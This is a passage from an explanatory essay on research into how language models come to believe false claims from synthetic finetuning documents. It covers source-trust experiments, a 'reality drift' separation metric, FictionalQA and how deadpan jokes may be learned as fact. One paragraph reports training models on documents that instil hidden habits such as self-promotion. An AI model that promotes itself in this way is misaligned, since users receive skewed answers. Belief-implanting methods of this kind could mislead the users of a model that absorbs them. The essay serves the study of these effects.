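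Work that began in 2023 had given a more hopeful answer. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia, a small model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". The training data also included definitions linking each string to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings.

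In the first stage, definitions with one tag were always right, and those with the other tag were always wrong. For example, if a definition with the first tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers to questions about "xyz" were true of her. The model could learn which tag marked the correct definitions only by comparing definitions with questions and answers elsewhere in the data.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, without any questions, and then tested it on those strings. It answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage had rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently, but it had learned earlier to absorb statements with the reliable tag more readily.

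The effect was small, and it shrank when the tags were less consistently right or wrong. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which doesn't fit the idea of trust very well. So the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't explain this result.

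In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used a simpler design and GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that was large for its time but is very old now. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions that agreed with one of the two news sources. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

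When the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model gave the TechNews answer for 98 per cent of the remaining chatbots. The figure was 92 per cent when TechNews was right about only three chatbots in four, and 60 per cent, close to an even split, when the two sources were equally reliable. These tests only required the model to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

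### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that only the older experiments rewarded a model for telling the sources apart. Their training data contained disagreements and a way to settle them, so a model that learned which source was usually right could predict other text better. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed with one another. Every article gave the oven temperature as 450°F, whether it quoted a famous professor or nobody, so knowing the source didn't help to predict anything. The warnings had the same weakness because they appeared on every synthetic document and no other document showed what was true.

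Repetition may also have hidden a small effect. After 40,000 consistent documents, belief in the plausible claims was already so high that a respected name could raise it only a little. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, by contrast, looked for a slight difference in how well a model absorbed short definitions. A fairer comparison would repeat the credibility experiment with 2,000 documents, when models are only beginning to accept a claim.

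But the models in the newer study had already been trained on web text, where sources often disagree. If that training had taught them to strongly trust respected institutions, this trust should have shown up when the names changed. Either models learn less about sources from their original training than the older experiments suggest, or their trust in institutions is too weak to matter when thousands of documents repeat the same claim.

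Even a model that learned to weigh sources could fall for the Cwmbran record, because it came from a normally reliable site.

### Is the Ondari River real?

Training on false documents can also change what a model accepts as true about topics the documents never mention. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) called this "reality drift" and devised a test for it. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger used the test in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* on models that had each learned a single false claim.

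The test asks whether something is real or fictional and supplies the start of the answer, "It is". The researchers then read off the probabilities of the next word and calculate:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

If the model gives "real" a probability of 6 per cent and "fictional" 2 per cent, with the rest spread over other words, p is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. Sutradhar and Roger averaged p over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. They used 24 pairs of real things and famous fictional ones, such as Eton College and Hogwarts, and 24 pairs of real things and ones they had made up, such as the Irrawaddy River and the "Ondari River".

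The final score, called separation, is the average p for the real things minus the average p for the unreal ones. It is 1 for a model that tells them apart perfectly and 0 for one that can't. Subtracting also cancels any general bias toward the word "real".

| Model (Qwen3-8B) | Average p, real things | Average p, unreal things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction, before finetuning | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
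| Famous fiction, after finetuning | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| New inventions, before finetuning | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| New inventions, after finetuning | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The figures after finetuning are averages over 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. Finetuning did not change the models' confidence that real things were real. Nearly all of the decline came from treating unreal things as real, especially newly invented ones.

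Models probably still recognized Hogwarts as fictional because they already knew the name, and familiarity seemed to help models that read about Bikini Bottom in the same way. A model's only clue about the Ondari River is that it has never seen the name. Before finetuning, that was apparently enough for it to answer "fictional". Afterwards it often wasn't, perhaps because the model had just read thousands of documents that confidently used unfamiliar names. A model finetuned this way would be bad at judging whether bixonimania is real.

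How the documents are presented makes a difference. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model on documents about roughly a thousand false claims, along with some ordinary conversations. A prompt before each document stated its false claim. The model's separation was 0.985 for famous fiction and 0.842 for new inventions, much better than that of the models trained on only one false claim each. The prompt explained the strange content, so the model needed to change its other beliefs less. The ordinary conversations may also have helped.

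Nutter and colleagues had found larger changes in October 2026, after training models on documents meant to give them hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. In one set of tests, Qwen3-14B's p for Harry Potter rose from 0.01 to 0.55. It rose only to 0.25 when the researchers instead trained an earlier version of the model, from before its chatbot training, and added the resulting change to the finished chatbot. A tag at the top of each document, like the one Slocum and colleagues used, roughly halved the average p for fictional things but also weakened the habits.

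The p of 0.55 comes from one forced choice between two words, so it doesn't mean that the model had forgotten who wrote the books. In probes of Qwen3-14B, real things came to look less real, while invented things changed little. The forced choice and the probes both showed that the gap between real and invented things had narrowed, but their results suggest different reasons.

Neither study included a shared joke. The closest item in Sutradhar and Roger's list is Atlantis, which they count as fiction and pair with Pompeii, although many people have searched for Atlantis. Shared jokes such as jackalopes and drop bears would be easy to add.

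### Learning from events that never happened

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used fewer documents about each subject than the experiments with false claims did. They had GPT-4o invent events, including the people and places involved, and write about each in the style of a news article, a social media feed, an encyclopedia entry, a corporate document and a blog post. They avoided fantasy and science fiction so that the style wouldn't reveal that the events were invented. They also wrote questions about the events and set aside any that GPT-4o could answer without the documents.

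The researchers then trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of about 5 per cent invented samples and 95 per cent ordinary web text. The models got better at answering questions about the events, so they had learned facts from documents that no other text confirmed. When invented samples made up 50 or 100 per cent of the training data, the models seemed to memorise the wording without ever learning anything more general.

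The models learned least from plain lists of facts and more from varied documents. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that, with the total number of documents fixed, greater variety hardly affected how a model answered direct questions about a false claim but greatly improved its use of the claim in related reasoning.

Some results also suggest that the models in FictionalQA partly learned what this kind of document tends to contain, instead of each separate fact. That would make the quiz a poorer test of whether they learned the facts, but it is close to how an insider who knows tall tales can guess that a jackalope will like whiskey. The questions tested only what happened in the invented events, not whether the models took them to be real, and the documents gave no sign that the events were fictional.

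### Jokes with few explanations and jokes with many

The jackalope has spread through the kind of material that was most effective in these experiments, which is varied documents that describe roughly the same animal. They include postcards, hunting licences, newspaper stories and a bill in the state legislature. By contrast, six hundred copies of the post about Klay Thompson's bricks contain very little variety, so a model trained on them might learn to recite the post without drawing any conclusions about crime in Sacramento.

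Suppose thousands of pages presented a joke like the jackalope deadpan, and almost none explained that it was a joke. If the claim were plausible, the experiments suggest that a model trained on those pages would probably learn it as a fact, use it in its reasoning and defend it when challenged. The pages wouldn't have to come from respectable sources, and an "April Fools" note on each one might not prevent this. The model's belief in an absurd claim would be less stable, and it might repeat the claim in one setting but reject it in another.

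Most local jokes never appear on thousands of pages. The Cwmbran record appeared on only a handful, which probably weren't enough for any model to come to believe it through training. For small jokes, retrieval is the more likely cause of a wrong answer, since a single retrieved page is enough to produce one.

Models learned to tell sources apart when their training data contained contradictions, and many explanations of a joke would contradict the deadpan versions. Unlike the deadpan text, explanations of drop bears also fit what the model learns elsewhere about koalas. So a separate article explaining a joke may help more than a disclaimer on the joke itself. This is a guess from experiments with different designs, and nobody seems to have compared the two directly. Someone could invent a joke, train models on the same deadpan pages with different numbers of explanations, and ask each model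 whether the claim is true, who says it and whether they believe it.

The last of those questions may be the hardest to get right. Slocum and colleagues found that plausible falsehoods were much easier to implant than absurd ones, and "people in Douglas believe in jackalopes" is far more plausible than "jackalopes exist". A model has learned enough biology to contradict the second claim, but it has learned nothing comparable about what people in Douglas believe. The synthetic documents used in these experiments can't separate claims about the world from claims about what people believe, because the bakers in them both use 450°F ovens and believe in using them.

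All of this relies on finetuning with uniform documents, which differs from how a model first learns about jackalopes. In the original training, deadpan pages are a tiny share of a huge and varied collection. Much of that collection is openly fictional. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite an estimate that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. A model therefore trains on a lot of text about people who don't exist, along with reviews and encyclopedia entries that identify them as characters. Developers then train it to answer accurately. Synthetic documents usually come after both stages and repeat a single claim thousands of times.

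Such narrow training leaves marks that ordinary training may not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing a model's activations before and after finetuning reveals what the training was about. The models it studied included some trained on false claims about cakes and Roman concrete. Nutter and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the drift comes from altering a finished chatbot, since the drift was smaller when they learned the change on the earlier version. The collapse in separation for new inventions is therefore probably worse than anything drop bear pages do in ordinary training. The number of documents needed to implant a claim may also differ, in either direction, when those documents are scattered among billions of others.
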